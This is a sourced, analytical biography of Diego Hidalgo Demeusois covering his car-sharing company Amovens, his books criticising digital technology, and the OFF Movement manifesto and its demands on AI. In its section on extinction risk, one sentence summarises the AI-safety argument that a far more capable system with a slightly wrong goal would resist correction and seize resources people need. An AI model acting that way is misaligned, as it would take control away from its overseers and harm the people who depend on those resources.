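# Diego Hidalgo Demeusois: career, books and campaign on digital technology

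## Education, early research and companies

Diego Hidalgo Demeusois, born in Paris in 1983, is a Spanish-French entrepreneur who founded the car-sharing platform Amovens and later became a public critic of digital technology. He wrote two books on the subject, *Anestesiados* (2021) and *Retomar el control* (2024). In 2024 he also launched the OFF Movement, a network that campaigns for limits on digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI).

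Hidalgo uses his earlier career to support his arguments about digital technology. In IE Insights' *In Conversation with Enrique Dans and Diego Hidalgo* (2022), a filmed discussion with a professor of innovation, he said he had wanted to be an entrepreneur before he started writing, so as not to write from a purely theoretical standpoint. In the University of Cambridge's *Can switching OFF reconnect us all?*, an alumni profile from after the OFF launch, he traces the campaign to research he did on Facebook as a student. His student research and the kind of technology business he ran are therefore relevant to judging his warnings about algorithms and AI, though neither involved building AI systems.

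### Degrees and a study of early Facebook

Hidalgo took a first degree in philosophy, politics and economics at Sciences Po, the Paris institute of political studies, spending one year as an exchange student at University College London. He visited Cambridge that year and decided to return there to study. He first took a master's in international relations. Aspen Institute España's notice for a public talk, *Tech & Society with Diego Hidalgo Demeusois* (2022), lists that degree at Sciences Po too, along with a period at the University of Bologna, for which it gives no date or qualification. In 2006 he entered Girton College, Cambridge, for an MPhil, a master's degree, in sociology. Jacinto Gutiérrez-Lorca's academic journal review of *Anestesiados. La humanidad bajo el imperio de la tecnología* (2022) lists the same three degrees.

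At Cambridge, Hidalgo set out to study how technology affects social capital, the value that people and societies draw from their relationships. He has said that he had never heard of social media when he arrived and was struck by how many students were talking about Facebook, then about two years old. Facebook became his case study. Some people found the topic trivial, but his supervisor, Professor John Thompson, supported it.

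Hidalgo interviewed students from different Cambridge colleges. By his account, they talked readily about social media and already knew how much it affected their relationships. They used Facebook to scrutinise one another's lives. One student told him she would not date anyone who was not on Facebook, because she would find the absence suspicious. Hidalgo concluded that even staying off the site changed how others saw a person.

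Refusing a voluntary service can put a person at a disadvantage once other people start to draw conclusions from the refusal. The student's remark illustrates how that might begin, though it is a single remark from one interview at one university.

Only Hidalgo's later recollection of the study is public. In the profile, he doesn't say how many interviews he conducted, list the questions or explain how he analysed the answers. He also says he saw "an addictive tendency" in Facebook from the beginning. He may well have, but he was speaking more than fifteen years later, as the head of a campaign against compulsive use of social media, and hindsight could easily have shaped his memory.

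Hidalgo had mentioned researching online social networks at the start of the Facebook era in an earlier interview with Evgeny Bazhan in *Peer-to-Peer Ride-Sharing* (2019), two years before his first book appeared and well before he had a movement to promote. He counted the research among the things that led him to found a technology company. He added that digital tools are at their best when they bring people into actual human contact, and did not mention addiction. The two accounts are compatible, since a person can find a technology harmful in one form and want to build it in another. Still, the 2019 interview is a reason not to assume that Hidalgo had already worked out the argument of his later books at 23.

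### The Clinton Foundation, charity work and an embassy post

Hidalgo was tempted to stay in academia but wanted to apply the research outside it. In 2007 he worked in New York at the Clinton Foundation, former US president Bill Clinton's charity. The foundation was then leading an initiative against climate change, and Hidalgo told Bazhan that he first felt there how urgent it was to find practical, collective ways to deal with the problem. He also met social entrepreneurs, people who pursue a social aim through a private company. He has not said what his job was, how long he held it, or whether he worked on the climate initiative himself.

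His documented work for charities and other public bodies before 2024 is modest. Aspen Institute España names him as a founding trustee of the United Way Spain Foundation, part of an international network of community charities, and adds that he works with several non-governmental organisations. A 2017 legal notice in the Spanish state gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado, records that a foundation's trustees gave powers to seven people, including Hidalgo, and that any two of them could act together on its behalf. Such powers let someone sign for a foundation but don't show who founded it, so the claim that he was a founding trustee relies on the Aspen biography.

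The University of Cambridge also calls Hidalgo a "diplomat", without naming a post. The term is fair if it is taken to mean a junior post at a small mission, in this case the embassy of the Sovereign Order of Malta in Rabat, Morocco. The order is a Catholic body that governs no territory but exchanges ambassadors with many states, and much of its embassies' work is humanitarian. The embassy's *Structure of the Embassy* lists Hidalgo as "Advisor", with the date 23 June 2021, below the ambassador and a minister counsellor. Aspen Institute España gives the title as Counsellor, probably a different translation of the same French word. Hidalgo was still active at the embassy in June 2023, when it named him and the minister counsellor in news of an activity to support disabled children in Midelt.

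Neither Cambridge nor Aspen mentions Hidalgo Demeusois holding a post at a think tank. He is easily confused with Diego Hidalgo Schnur, who has a long record in that field. According to the Club de Madrid, an association of former heads of state and government, Hidalgo Schnur was born in Madrid in 1942, worked at the World Bank, co-founded the company that publishes the newspaper *El País*, and founded FRIDE, a foundation for international relations. He also founded the European Council on Foreign Relations with George Soros. Both men have links to Amovens, where Hidalgo Schnur sat on the board.

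### How Amovens works

Amovens began in 2009 as a carpooling website. Drivers posted trips they were already planning to make, with the number of free seats, and passengers going the same way contacted them and paid part of the expenses. Most trips ran between cities. The company also built versions for employers, universities and local authorities that wanted to encourage carpooling on daily commutes.

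*Spanish car sharing platform Amovens acquired by GoMore* (2015), a report by the Spanish start-up news site Novobrief, names Hidalgo as the founder of Amovens and mentions no co-founder. *Amovens, the platform that provides 360-degree mobility through the integration of services*, an undated company profile by Startups Real, refers to "founders" without naming them. Gutiérrez-Lorca calls Hidalgo the founder of Amovens but the co-founder of a different company, which suggests that the choice of "founder" is deliberate. According to Startups Real, the name Amovens comes from the Latin for "moving", and the company chose it because it was not Spanish and did not describe the service, in case the business expanded abroad.

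In 2015 Amovens took no commission from drivers or passengers. It earned money from sponsorships and from services sold to companies, universities and government agencies. A spokesperson had told Novobrief a few months earlier that the company planned to start earning money from consumers too, but never by charging a commission as competitors did. Its main competitor was BlaBlaCar, which had more than 10 million users in 14 markets.

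Amovens was quite different from the platforms Hidalgo would later attack. Its sponsors presumably cared about traffic to the site, but the service matched strangers for car rides and didn't depend on holding their attention for hours. Hidalgo learned what it takes to start a technology company in Spain, and told Dans that regulation made it "really frustrating". Running Amovens would not have shown him how advertising built on personal data works from the inside.

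The second service was peer-to-peer car rental, in which private owners rent out their cars through a platform. It makes use of cars on days when they would otherwise stand parked, whereas carpooling fills empty seats on trips drivers are already making. The owner recovers some of the cost of having a car, and someone nearby can use one for a weekend without buying it.

The third service was leasing. A customer leases a car for months or years, paying in instalments, and can use the same platform to rent it out on days when it is free or offer seats on longer trips. The rental income goes toward the lease payments. Startups Real reports that the company expected people to move through the three services as they got older and earned more. A young person would start with carpooling because it is cheap, then use some first savings to rent a car for a weekend with friends. With a first job, the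 same person would take out a lease and begin supplying a car and seats to younger users.

Hidalgo's stated aim was to cut carbon dioxide emissions. He told Bazhan that telling people to drive less is useless unless they have a competitive alternative, and that owners who share their cars generally drive them less. This is plausible, but he offered no measurements, and the effect depends on what people would otherwise have done. Sharing a ride saves nearly all the fuel that a passenger's own car would have burned, but little or nothing if the passenger would have taken the train, and cheap seats may tempt some people into trips they would not have made. Aspen Institute España reports that he won a "Young Social Entrepreneurs" prize in 2012, when the business offered only carpooling.

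### The 2015 deal with GoMore

In March 2015 Amovens joined GoMore, a Danish company that offered carpooling and peer-to-peer car rental. Hidalgo told Bazhan in 2019 that Amovens had grown "after merging" with GoMore, and Startups Real also describes a merger, but the University of Cambridge and Aspen Institute España write that GoMore acquired Amovens.

Reports from the time indicate fairly clearly that GoMore acquired Amovens. Novobrief reported an acquisition, and an Amovens spokesperson confirmed the story. The news site Oresund Startups, which covered the deal from the Danish side, wrote that GoMore had "just bought" the Spanish service. Its report quotes GoMore's founder and director, Matias Dalsgaard, on an ambition to change transport throughout the world, and describes Spain as the first of many steps in an international expansion. Dalsgaard expected to enter at least three new countries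 that year. These plans also suggest that GoMore was the buyer. The companies did not disclose the terms, so Amovens's owners may have taken GoMore shares as payment, in which case "merging" would be a loose but honest description of how the deal felt to them. Hidalgo told Novobrief only that the deal followed long conversations and was good for everyone involved.

The similar size of the two companies may also explain the softer word. GoMore, the buyer, had about 250,000 users across Denmark, Sweden and Norway, and Amovens had about 220,000 in Spain. GoMore had also raised only about $2.5 million from investors by then.

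The timing also affects who should get credit for what. Hidalgo built the carpooling community and the brand, but the rental service came from GoMore in Denmark. Hidalgo told Bazhan that peer-to-peer rental was the key development, something "we added" a couple of years after the start, but Amovens still offered only carpooling when it was sold, six years after its founding. Oresund Startups and Novobrief both reported a plan to launch GoMore's kind of rental service in Spain under the Amovens brand, and Startups Real likewise credits the deal with bringing the three-service model to Spain. GoMore wanted to add rental partly because a platform that combines the two services earns considerably more per user than one that offers either alone.

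Hidalgo was chief executive at the time of the sale. By December 2018, Mario Carranza, a former business development director at the ride-hailing company Cabify, held the post. Luis Núñez, who interviewed Carranza in *Mobility and Digitization with Amovens* (2018), put the company's 2017 earnings at more than 12 million euros. That figure is probably turnover, not profit, because Startups Real, looking ahead to 2020, still described being able to grow without outside money as a goal. Hidalgo still spoke publicly for Amovens as its founder in 2019, but he was no longer running it when he published *Anestesiados*.

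The Amovens brand is still in use after several rounds of consolidation. In May 2026 GoMore combined with the European arm of Getaround, a car-sharing company strong in France. Orrick's *Getaround Combines European Operations with GoMore* (2026), a notice from the law firm that advised Getaround, lists 11 countries for the enlarged GoMore and gives Amovens as its name in Spain. The Cambridge profile's statement that Amovens "now operates in eight European countries" almost certainly describes the whole Danish group, since Orrick lists seven countries for GoMore before the combination.

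### How many people use it

The published user numbers come from the company, from GoMore or from biographies of Hidalgo, and they do not all count the same thing.

| Date | Users | Area | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | 220,000 | Spain | Novobrief, from a GoMore statement |
| December 2018 | 1.5 million | Not given | Carranza, to Núñez |
| April 2019 | About 1.5 million "active" | Spain | Hidalgo, to Bazhan |
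| April 2019 | About 2.5 million | All of Europe | Hidalgo, to Bazhan |
| Undated, before 2020 | More than 2 million | Not given | Startups Real |
| February 2022 | Nearly 2 million | Not given | Aspen Institute España |
| 2024 or later | About 2.5 million | Spain | University of Cambridge |

The growth between 2015 and 2019 looks real, since two people gave the same figure of 1.5 million users within four months of each other. That is nearly seven times the number at the sale. Over the same period, GoMore's users elsewhere grew from about 250,000 to about a million, so Spain grew faster than the Nordic countries and came to account for three-fifths of the total.

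The figures after 2019 are less clear. A rise in Spain from 1.5 million users to nearly 2 million in 2022 and 2.5 million a few years later would be ordinary growth. However, Hidalgo gave exactly 2.5 million as the total for the whole of Europe in 2019, and whoever wrote the alumni profile could easily have mistaken that old total for a Spanish one. The figure of more than two million from before 2020 doesn't help, because it is higher than the one for 2022. The figures may also count different things. Hidalgo spoke of active users in 2019 without saying how recently someone had to have travelled to count as active, and the other figures may include everyone who ever opened an account. A cautious reader can rely on 1.5 million in Spain in 2019 and treat 2.5 million as unconfirmed.

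Hidalgo and Aspen Institute España both call Amovens the first car-sharing platform in Spain. This is plausible for carpooling, since Amovens started in 2009, but not for peer-to-peer rental. When Amovens was preparing to enter the rental market in 2015, Novobrief named a Spanish company, SocialCar, as one of the rivals already there.

### Spacebee, Pontejos and Ballensworth

Hidalgo's other ventures are much less well documented. Gutiérrez-Lorca names him as co-founder of Spacebee, a platform for renting meeting rooms and classrooms. The idea is similar to that of Amovens, but with empty rooms instead of parked cars. Pontejos, which Aspen Institute España lists among the companies he founded, restores old buildings and is not a technology business.

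Ballensworth is an investment fund. Hidalgo told the University of Cambridge that it invests in early-stage companies on condition that they have a positive impact on the environment or society. He did not give the fund's size, name any of its companies or explain how it judges impact, which is the hard part of impact investing. He spoke of Ballensworth in the present tense in the same interview in which he asked people to take social media off their phones for a month, so he was still backing start-ups while campaigning against much of what the technology industry makes.

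## The books and their argument about technology and AI

Hidalgo published *Anestesiados* in 2021 and *Retomar el control* in 2024, both with the Madrid publisher Catarata. He told Dans that he had wanted business experience first, but he said this after *Anestesiados* came out, so it may describe a real plan or only how he saw those years in retrospect. As for the subject, he said in the same IE Insights discussion that the pandemic had made people's lives very digital and that this called for deeper reflection.

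### The argument of *Anestesiados*

The title means "anaesthetised". Hidalgo compares people who live with digital technology to patients under anaesthetic, who lose something without feeling it. According to Gutiérrez-Lorca's 2022 review, his argument starts from three stages in the history of technology.

In the "solid" stage, a device stayed in one place and people used it at particular times, as with a desktop computer. They could disconnect just by leaving the room. In the "liquid" stage, people could use technology anywhere, at any time, as with the smartphone. In the "gaseous" stage, technology merges with daily life and even with the body, through products such as augmented-reality contact lenses and nanorobots. Gutiérrez-Lorca calls this last stage both current and imminent, but "imminent" is closer to the truth, since neither product was on the consumer market in 2021.

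The scheme is loose as history, but it makes the useful point that people used to be offline by default and now have to choose to be, many times a day. Early in the book, Hidalgo writes of saving the off button as the last bit of freedom in private life. He later built a campaign, the OFF Movement, around the same image, and its *About us* page gives its aim as "reviving the Off button".

Many companies earn more the longer people stay, so they have a reason to make that decision hard. They compete for attention and, Hidalgo writes, try to create a relationship of dependence. Notifications call people back to an app. Fear of missing something and the wish for approval keep them checking it, and being followed creates some pressure to follow back. Scrolling gives small, quick rewards. Hidalgo thinks all this also makes people more impatient in general.

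Hidalgo was still making this case five years later. In *Sleeptech*, a blog post of 7 April 2026, he cited figures from a US lawsuit against TikTok, according to which 19% of users aged 13 to 15 and 25% of those aged 16 and 17 were active on the app between midnight and 5 a.m. He doesn't say whether the figures count teenagers who did this every night or only once.

Hidalgo then turns from time to decisions. He argues that companies use personal data to predict what people will want, ideally before they know it themselves. The companies' suggestions are often convenient, so people accept them and gradually stop thinking about the choice. This leads to technological dependence, in which people rely on digital tools so much that they lose skills, choices or the practical option of doing without them. Hidalgo told Dans that people had handed over some skills too quickly, such as memory and the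 sense of direction.

Hidalgo also argues that people mostly don't notice the loss of freedom. Gutiérrez-Lorca illustrates this with George Orwell's *1984*, in which people know they are watched through screens in their homes. Map, messaging and shopping apps also record what their users do, but many users don't know how much is recorded or what the consequences are.

The last step of the argument concerns power. People hand over data in exchange for free services, and because they pay nothing, they seldom ask what happens to it. A company such as Google then surrounds them with connected products, from email to maps to file storage. Large companies buy or eliminate smaller rivals, and free services leave little room for competitors that charge money and collect less data. Hidalgo compares the biggest companies to sovereign states without territory.

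Gutiérrez-Lorca cites Libra, the currency that Facebook announced in 2019, to support that comparison. It turned out to be a poor example, because states still had more power than Facebook, at least over money. Regulators objected to Libra, and the association behind the project sold its assets in January 2022.

Hidalgo's argument also has an internal problem. He writes that the internet giants have become so unavoidable that damage to their reputation "does not affect their use at all". If that is right, many people already know about the scandals and stay because their friends, employers or schools use the same services. These people are dependent rather than anaesthetised, so better information would do little for them, although it helps people who don't know what they are giving up.

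### Falling IQ scores

While discussing the effects of technology, Gutiérrez-Lorca notes that IQ scores, which rose through most of the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), have since begun to fall in several countries. He says this directly after observing that people who spend more time with technology don't necessarily get better at using it. He never quite says that technology is the cause of the fall, but most readers would infer that it is.

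The claim may not be Hidalgo's. Gutiérrez-Lorca gives page numbers when he quotes *Anestesiados*, but here he cites only a 2016 literature review of the "negative Flynn effect". He could be repeating a passage from the book or adding support of his own, so it would be unfair to attribute the claim to Hidalgo without a page reference.

Smartphones and social media don't explain why the fall began. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg studied the scores of Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991, who took the tests for military service at about 18. Scores rose until the men born around 1975 and then declined. Those men took the tests in the 1990s, so the decline began before smartphones or social media were in use.

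Bratsberg and Rogeberg found the same decline between older and younger brothers, which points to an environmental cause rather than a change in which families were having children. They listed media exposure, schooling and health among the possible causes but did not test the causes against one another. Television or video games could have played a part, but the study gives no particular reason to think so.

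### Remedies, and the question of blame

Hidalgo ends *Anestesiados* with two kinds of remedy, the first of which is legal. He wants to ban the trade in personal data, give people the right to have their information erased, and let them hold companies to account for fraud or hacking. People in the European Union already had a right to erasure under the General Data Protection Regulation, which had applied since 2018. A ban on the trade in data would go much further, because it would remove the income that pays for many free services.

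Hidalgo's other remedies are for individuals. He recommends choosing paid apps over free ones, being suspicious of apps made for small children, and using browsers and other tools that protect privacy. He also wants people to treat algorithms as a guide and make the final decision themselves.

Paying for a service changes what the company needs from its customers, but it doesn't guarantee how the company will handle their data. Oura sells a $300 ring that measures sleep and also charges a monthly subscription, yet in *Sleeptech* Hidalgo still asks where the data goes.

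Gutiérrez-Lorca reads the book as saying that technology is not dangerous in itself and that everything depends on how people use it. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his summary, in which every interaction with technology is designed to hold attention for as long as possible. If companies design a product to be hard to put down, it seems odd to blame the harm on how people use it.

The two can fit together if "use" includes what companies and governments do with technology, not just what someone does with a phone. Hidalgo's comments to Dans support that reading. He said he had nothing against search engines and used DuckDuckGo and Qwant. He avoided Google because of micro-targeted advertising, which uses personal data to target individuals or very small groups. He said his objections to the company dated from 2003, and that it had created a market selling "small lots of our freedom",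 which the law should ban.

So Hidalgo mainly blames a business model and the design that follows from it, but this doesn't explain the loss of skills he also describes. A paid map app with no advertising and perfect privacy would weaken its users' sense of direction just as much as a free one. The reviewer's reading is more accurate for lost skills, because the harm depends on how often people use the tool and whether they still practise without it.

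### Solutionism and *Retomar el control*

Solutionism is the belief that every human problem has a technological solution. In *Anestesiados*, Hidalgo links it to the promise that an algorithm will always do better than a person. People who accept that promise start to see humans as the problem. They also become more willing to accept surveillance, because the data seems to serve health, safety or convenience.

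Gutiérrez-Lorca gives China's social credit system and the Saudi government's app Absher as examples, and says that such apps let husbands in some Gulf countries know where their wives are at all times. This overstates what Absher did, though the app was a serious means of control. It let male guardians grant or withdraw permission to travel and could alert them when a woman used her passport at a border, but it did not track her location continuously.

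*Retomar el control* ("Taking Back Control"), Hidalgo's second book, followed in 2024. The first book is one continuous argument, while the second is subtitled "50 reflections to rethink our digital future". Its title shifts the emphasis from diagnosis to response and is close to the subtitle of the OFF Manifesto, "Regaining Control Over Digital Technology". But the title is weak evidence of what fifty separate pieces argue, and isn't enough to credit the book with a new theory.

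*Sleeptech* shows more clearly how Hidalgo now handles a single case. He starts with worsening sleep. A French survey found that average weekend sleep fell by 34 minutes a night between 2019 and 2023. Screens take up time when people could be asleep, their blue light suppresses melatonin, and social media is more interesting than trying to sleep. The technology industry then sells rings, watches and apps that measure people's sleep. Some customers become so anxious about their nightly score that they sleep worse, a condition called orthosomnia.

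This circle is probably too neat. Hidalgo accepts that worse sleep has several causes, and he cites a 2024 study in which 42% of poor sleepers blamed anxiety. He doesn't say how many users of sleep trackers develop orthosomnia, or how many find the trackers useful. His case against solutionism is more convincing on what to try first, since someone who scrolls in bed until one in the morning should probably put the phone away before buying a sleep-tracking ring.

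### Superintelligence, transhumanism and generative AI

In *Anestesiados* (2021), Hidalgo writes about AI mostly as a competition between states. He says the major powers are racing to develop it, including for weapons, and none wants to end up at the mercy of the others. They therefore leave little room for ethical debate or openness. He also considers how such a race could endanger humanity.

Hidalgo went further in the 2022 discussion with Dans, who had said that machine learning research might never have happened if someone had persuaded society in the 1960s and 1970s that it was very dangerous. Hidalgo did not say whether that would have been a loss. He replied that there was "a huge question" about whether artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that matches the full range of human mental abilities and exceeds them, would ever exist. He then cited Bill Gates as a technology enthusiast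 who could not understand why more people weren't worried, since a superintelligence would be another intelligent species competing with humans.

Gates did write something similar in a 2015 question-and-answer session on Reddit, where he said he was concerned about superintelligence and didn't understand "why some people are not concerned". He didn't mention a rival species in that answer, so the idea looks like Hidalgo's own addition. Hidalgo didn't explain how such a system might come about or why it would compete with people instead of serving them, and most arguments about superintelligence depend on those points.

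He soon moved on to transhumanism, the movement to use technology to take human beings beyond their biological limits. He said that earlier changes in human life took generations, whereas a few organisations were now planning this one and carrying it out very fast. He objected that no democratic consensus supported it and that companies were pursuing it "in a somewhat underhanded way". Human enhancement could be undemocratic even if it worked as intended, so this worry is separate from the danger of superintelligence, which voters' approval would not necessarily remove.

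Dans answered that companies were simply exploring. He said that humans had always changed themselves and their surroundings, and that the move from early farming villages to cities took thousands of years. Hidalgo replied that some historians and anthropologists thought people had lived slightly better before farming than just after it. Dans objected that hunter-gatherers barely reached thirty, but that average is misleading because many deaths in childhood pull it down, and those who survived to adulthood often lived far longer. Hidalgo concluded that innovation does not necessarily mean human progress.

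The two also disagreed about who is in control. Hidalgo said that one or two people run companies that affect essential parts of human life. Dans thought it too easy to demonise a few chief executives, who work within limits set by regulation, competition and the market. He argued that innovations succeed because much of society sees them as good. But using a product shows approval only if people could also refuse it, and Hidalgo doubts that they can refuse the largest platforms.

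All of this came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it isn't a verdict on chatbots or other generative AI. Hidalgo's two signed posts on the OFF Movement's *Blog* between October 2025 and April 2026 are about phones, social media and sleep trackers. Victor Fersing, who heads the movement in France, wrote its April 2026 post on the risks of AI for companies. The OFF Manifesto covers AI, but it is a collective text. Hidalgo's argument about dependence would extend easily to software that writes and reasons for people, and those skills are much more central to most jobs than finding one's way.

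### The debate with Enrique Dans

Dans argued that Europe has practically no technology giants, largely because it regulated too much at the beginning. He said a country that holds back from regulating can grow faster, so rules put the country that adopts them at a disadvantage. Hidalgo granted much of this but replied that the real question was "the hierarchy of values", and that technologies which give states and companies so much control over individuals need clear limits, even if those limits somewhat reduce competitiveness.

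Dans offered no evidence that regulation held Europe back more than scarcer investment or a market divided by language, and Hidalgo did not quantify the cost he would accept. By the end, their positions were closer than they had seemed, since Dans also supported regulation, but only for problems that had already appeared. A company may be too large to avoid by then, though regulating earlier requires lawmakers to guess which harms will turn out to be real.

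Dans said he could hardly write by hand any more and was not troubled by losing the skill. Hidalgo thought that handing over mental abilities so quickly makes people "extremely vulnerable". Dans replied that he was underrating the brain's plasticity, its ability to adapt to its surroundings. He argued that people who can't write down a phone number will make sure they remember it, and that earlier fears about books and television came to nothing.

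Plasticity doesn't settle the matter in Dans's favour, because a brain that adapts to a map app may do so by getting worse at navigation. A little evidence supports this. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot, in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), tested 50 regular drivers and found poorer spatial memory among those who had used GPS more. They retested 13 of them three years later, a very small sample, and found a steeper decline in those who had used GPS more in between. The study doesn't show whether the loss matters to someone who always has a working phone, which is what Hidalgo and Dans really disagree about.

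Dans wanted children to use devices as soon as they are "old enough not to put them in their mouths", and to encounter technology in every school subject. He said that children whose parents refuse them a phone will use one at a friend's house, and use it badly. He compared this to sex education, which now starts earlier. Hidalgo answered that digital tools kill children's curiosity by getting them used to very fast rewards, and he doubted their brains were ready for such rewards. He added that giving a tablet to every pupil over five is not the same as teaching them about technology.

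Dans's comparison with sex education partly undermines his argument, since sex education gives children knowledge early without encouraging them to start having sex early. His point about displacement is stronger. In April 2026 the OFF Movement itself reported that pupils at schools that had banned smartphones were watching the same YouTube videos on school laptops. The schools then put most of the laptops away too, which solves the problem in the classroom but doesn't stop pupils from watching at a friend's house.

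The two men's discussion of children also turned to false news. Dans blamed schools for teaching that truth is found in a book, and wanted pupils to search widely and learn to filter what they find. Hidalgo agreed about filtering but gave another cause, saying that false news travels "about six times faster than real news" on social networks because it stirs up more emotion.

The figure almost certainly comes from Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral's *The spread of true and false news online* (2018). They followed about 126,000 chains of posts on Twitter between 2006 and 2017 about stories that fact-checkers had investigated. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Hidalgo therefore had the number right, but it applies only to Twitter and to stories doubtful enough for someone to check.

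Vosoughi and colleagues also found that replies to false stories expressed more surprise and disgust, which fits Hidalgo's remark about emotion. Their study offers less support for blaming algorithms. Automated accounts spread true and false stories about equally, so the difference came from people choosing what to share, and Twitter showed posts mainly in chronological order until 2016. If human choices drive the spread, teaching people to filter, as Dans proposed, might help.

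### The new digital divide

The older idea of a digital divide is between people with and without access to technology. Hidalgo told Dans in 2022 that the real divide was between people who understand how algorithms can control them and people who do not. The second group, he said, hand over more and more of their lives because it is convenient. Dans agreed that the problem was worrying and said the answer was education, including learning to program. Hidalgo was more interested in teaching ordinary users about the consequences of the technology they use.

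By 8 October 2025, Hidalgo had shifted his emphasis to class differences. *Another Illustration of the NEW Digital Divide* (Hidalgo, 2025) uses a news report about Prince William's strict rules on mobile phones as an example. Almost everyone can now get a smartphone, he wrote, but wealthier and more educated parents are more likely to limit their children's access. Poorer families find such limits harder to set. He compared the pattern to obesity, which is also more common among poorer people. *Anestesiados* similarly describes Silicon Valley professionals who send their children to Waldorf schools, which favour creative work over screens.

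This divide is different from the one of 2022. Education would do little for a parent who already understands how an app holds a child's attention but has no childcare, no garden and a job that ends at nine in the evening. Hidalgo gives no data on income and screen time in the post. His only figure is an average age of eight for a first smartphone in Kenya, which he heard from Calvin Odera of the Digital Health and Education Network Kenya, a group that has worked with the OFF Movement.

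He also goes too far in writing that the old concern about access has proved to be "the opposite" of the truth. More than two billion people were still offline in 2025, according to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technology. Someone without a connection can't apply for a job online, even if their attention is well protected. Both divides can exist in the same country, and even in the same family at different times.

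The post also shows a problem with the advice in *Anestesiados* to choose paid services. If privacy and calmer design cost money, wealthier people will buy them and everyone else will keep the free versions that depend on advertising. Hidalgo's answer in 2025 was "robust regulations", which would at least protect people who can't pay.

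## The OFF Movement: demands, campaigns and results

Hidalgo launched the OFF Movement in 2024, the year his second book came out. He told the University of Cambridge that he wanted to send "an emergency message" to the public and the authorities about technology's power to exploit human weaknesses. The movement grew out of the OFF Manifesto, which it published in English as *Regaining Control over Digital Technology*. Hidalgo apparently presented the manifesto on 21 February 2024, judging by the file name of a picture on its web page.

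A non-profit foundation runs the movement, with the journalist Rommy Artigas as secretary general. The OFF Movement lists four board members: the former television news anchor Pedro Piqueras, the former director of the Royal Spanish Academy Darío Villanueva, Cristina Manzano of the Ibero-American General Secretariat, and Alejandro Romero, who runs the data analysis company Alto Intelligence. It lists Hidalgo as founder, not as a board member, but Cambridge calls him the movement's head. The actress Sophie Winkleman is the movement's ambassador in the United Kingdom.

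### Who wrote and signed the Manifesto

The English text names no author. The French edition, OFF Movement's *Reprendre le contrôle sur la technologie numérique* (2024), lists only "Manifeste OFF" as the copyright holder. The OFF Movement's *Right to Digital Disconnection*, a page about a later protest, calls Hidalgo the Manifesto's "promoter", which could mean that he wrote it or that he brought together the people who did.

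Hidalgo probably wrote much of the text, since the fading sense of direction, the trade in human freedom and the off button all appear in his first book or his debate with Dans. But the signatories endorsed all of it, including the passages on AI, so it is safer to read it as a shared position than as his personal statement.

The movement says that more than 300 prominent people have signed its manifesto. The OFF Movement's *Signatories of the Manifesto* has only about 200 entries, some of them organisations, above a separate list of ordinary supporters. The movement may be slow to update the page. Some of the people among the 200 are also not clearly prominent. They include a schoolteacher and an accountant, alongside former ministers, a former head of UNESCO and the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield. A few signatories are connected to Hidalgo's own career, such as Søren Riis, a co-founder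 of GoMore.

Many signatories work in business, and some have a stake in the demands. The chief executives of Prisa Media and Atresmedia signed the Manifesto, which calls for a ban on micro-targeted advertising. Their companies compete with Google and Meta for advertising money, so a ban could well help them. The Manifesto also calls for constitutional protection of brain data, yet María López signed it even though she heads Bitbrain, which makes devices that record brain activity. The list shows that the text appeals to many people who don't dislike technology, perhaps partly because its wording is so general.

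### From dependence to extinction

The signatories have three main concerns. The first is the growing gap between what humans and machines can do, which lets whoever controls the machines control other people, for profit or security. The second is dependence on digital infrastructure, because criminals or terrorists can paralyse systems people need to live. The third is that machines are becoming so complex and autonomous that even their makers struggle to understand them, and that machines increasingly give orders to humans.

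Machines beyond human understanding could do harm even if everyone involved meant well. That danger needs a separate argument from the harm done by human wrongdoers, such as a company that manipulates its customers or a criminal who attacks a hospital.

The Manifesto lists eight harms that the signatories already see, with sources in an appendix. The sources vary in quality. A cyberattack on a Barcelona hospital in 2023 is a good example of dangerous dependence. For the loss of mental abilities, the appendix cites a *Forbes* article that compares the rise of technology with a fall in IQ, although the fall in Norway began before smartphones existed. It also cites a 2017 experiment by Adrian Ward and others, which found that a phone's mere presence reduces the mental capacity available for other things. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health*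 (2025), which reports a later trial, Castelo, Kushlev, Ward and colleagues acknowledge that such effects do not always replicate, though pooled studies find a small effect.

The Spanish edition of the OFF Movement's paper, *Retomemos el control sobre la tecnología digital*, calls electoral distortions "demostradas" (proven). The English edition omits this word and is more accurate, because the appendix relies on the case of Cambridge Analytica, a firm that supplied Donald Trump's campaign with data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The case shows that there was an attempt to influence voters, but it doesn't show that the attempt changed how they voted.

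In the preamble, the signatories write that much of today's digital technology and AI leaves people vulnerable to manipulation, surveillance and falsehood. They warn that if this model takes hold, the world may irreversibly become one with no place for humanity, because the "logics at play" don't recognise human interests. They say it could "even lead to the very extinction of our species". In the next sentence, they treat this existential risk as established.

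The signatories support the beginning of this chain with examples and sources. They also give some reason to think the damage would be hard to undo, because a few companies hold dominant positions, but they don't show that it would be irreversible. They only assert the step to extinction. The appendix doesn't address it, and the text doesn't explain how people who are watched, distracted and manipulated would die out, when a government or company that wants to control people generally needs them alive.

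The concern about autonomous machines could supply the missing step. AI safety researchers argue that if a system were far more capable than people and its goal differed slightly from the one its makers intended, it would have reason to resist correction and take resources people need. The signatories don't make this argument or cite anyone who does.

The Manifesto may also mean something other than extinction, since it ends by appealing for humanity's "permanence as a free species". Philosophers often count a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. The evidence on surveillance and manipulation is much more relevant to that danger than to extinction, but the signatories would still have to show that the loss is permanent.

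### The demands

The signatories propose "exploring" their measures, so the list is more an agenda than a draft law. Two demands directly concern AI. One is an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The signatories don't define autonomy, which is the difficult part because some ships' defences can already fire at incoming missiles without an order, and few navies would give them up.

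The other is strict approval before "certain disruptive technologies" reach the market, as with medicines and food. This is potentially the most important demand for AI, but the comparison with medicines has limits. A drug company tests whether a substance helps patients with a particular disease, whereas a chatbot has many uses and its maker may change it every few weeks. Regulators could still test for specific dangers, such as help with making weapons. The Manifesto doesn't specify which technologies would need approval, who would give it or what a company would have to prove.

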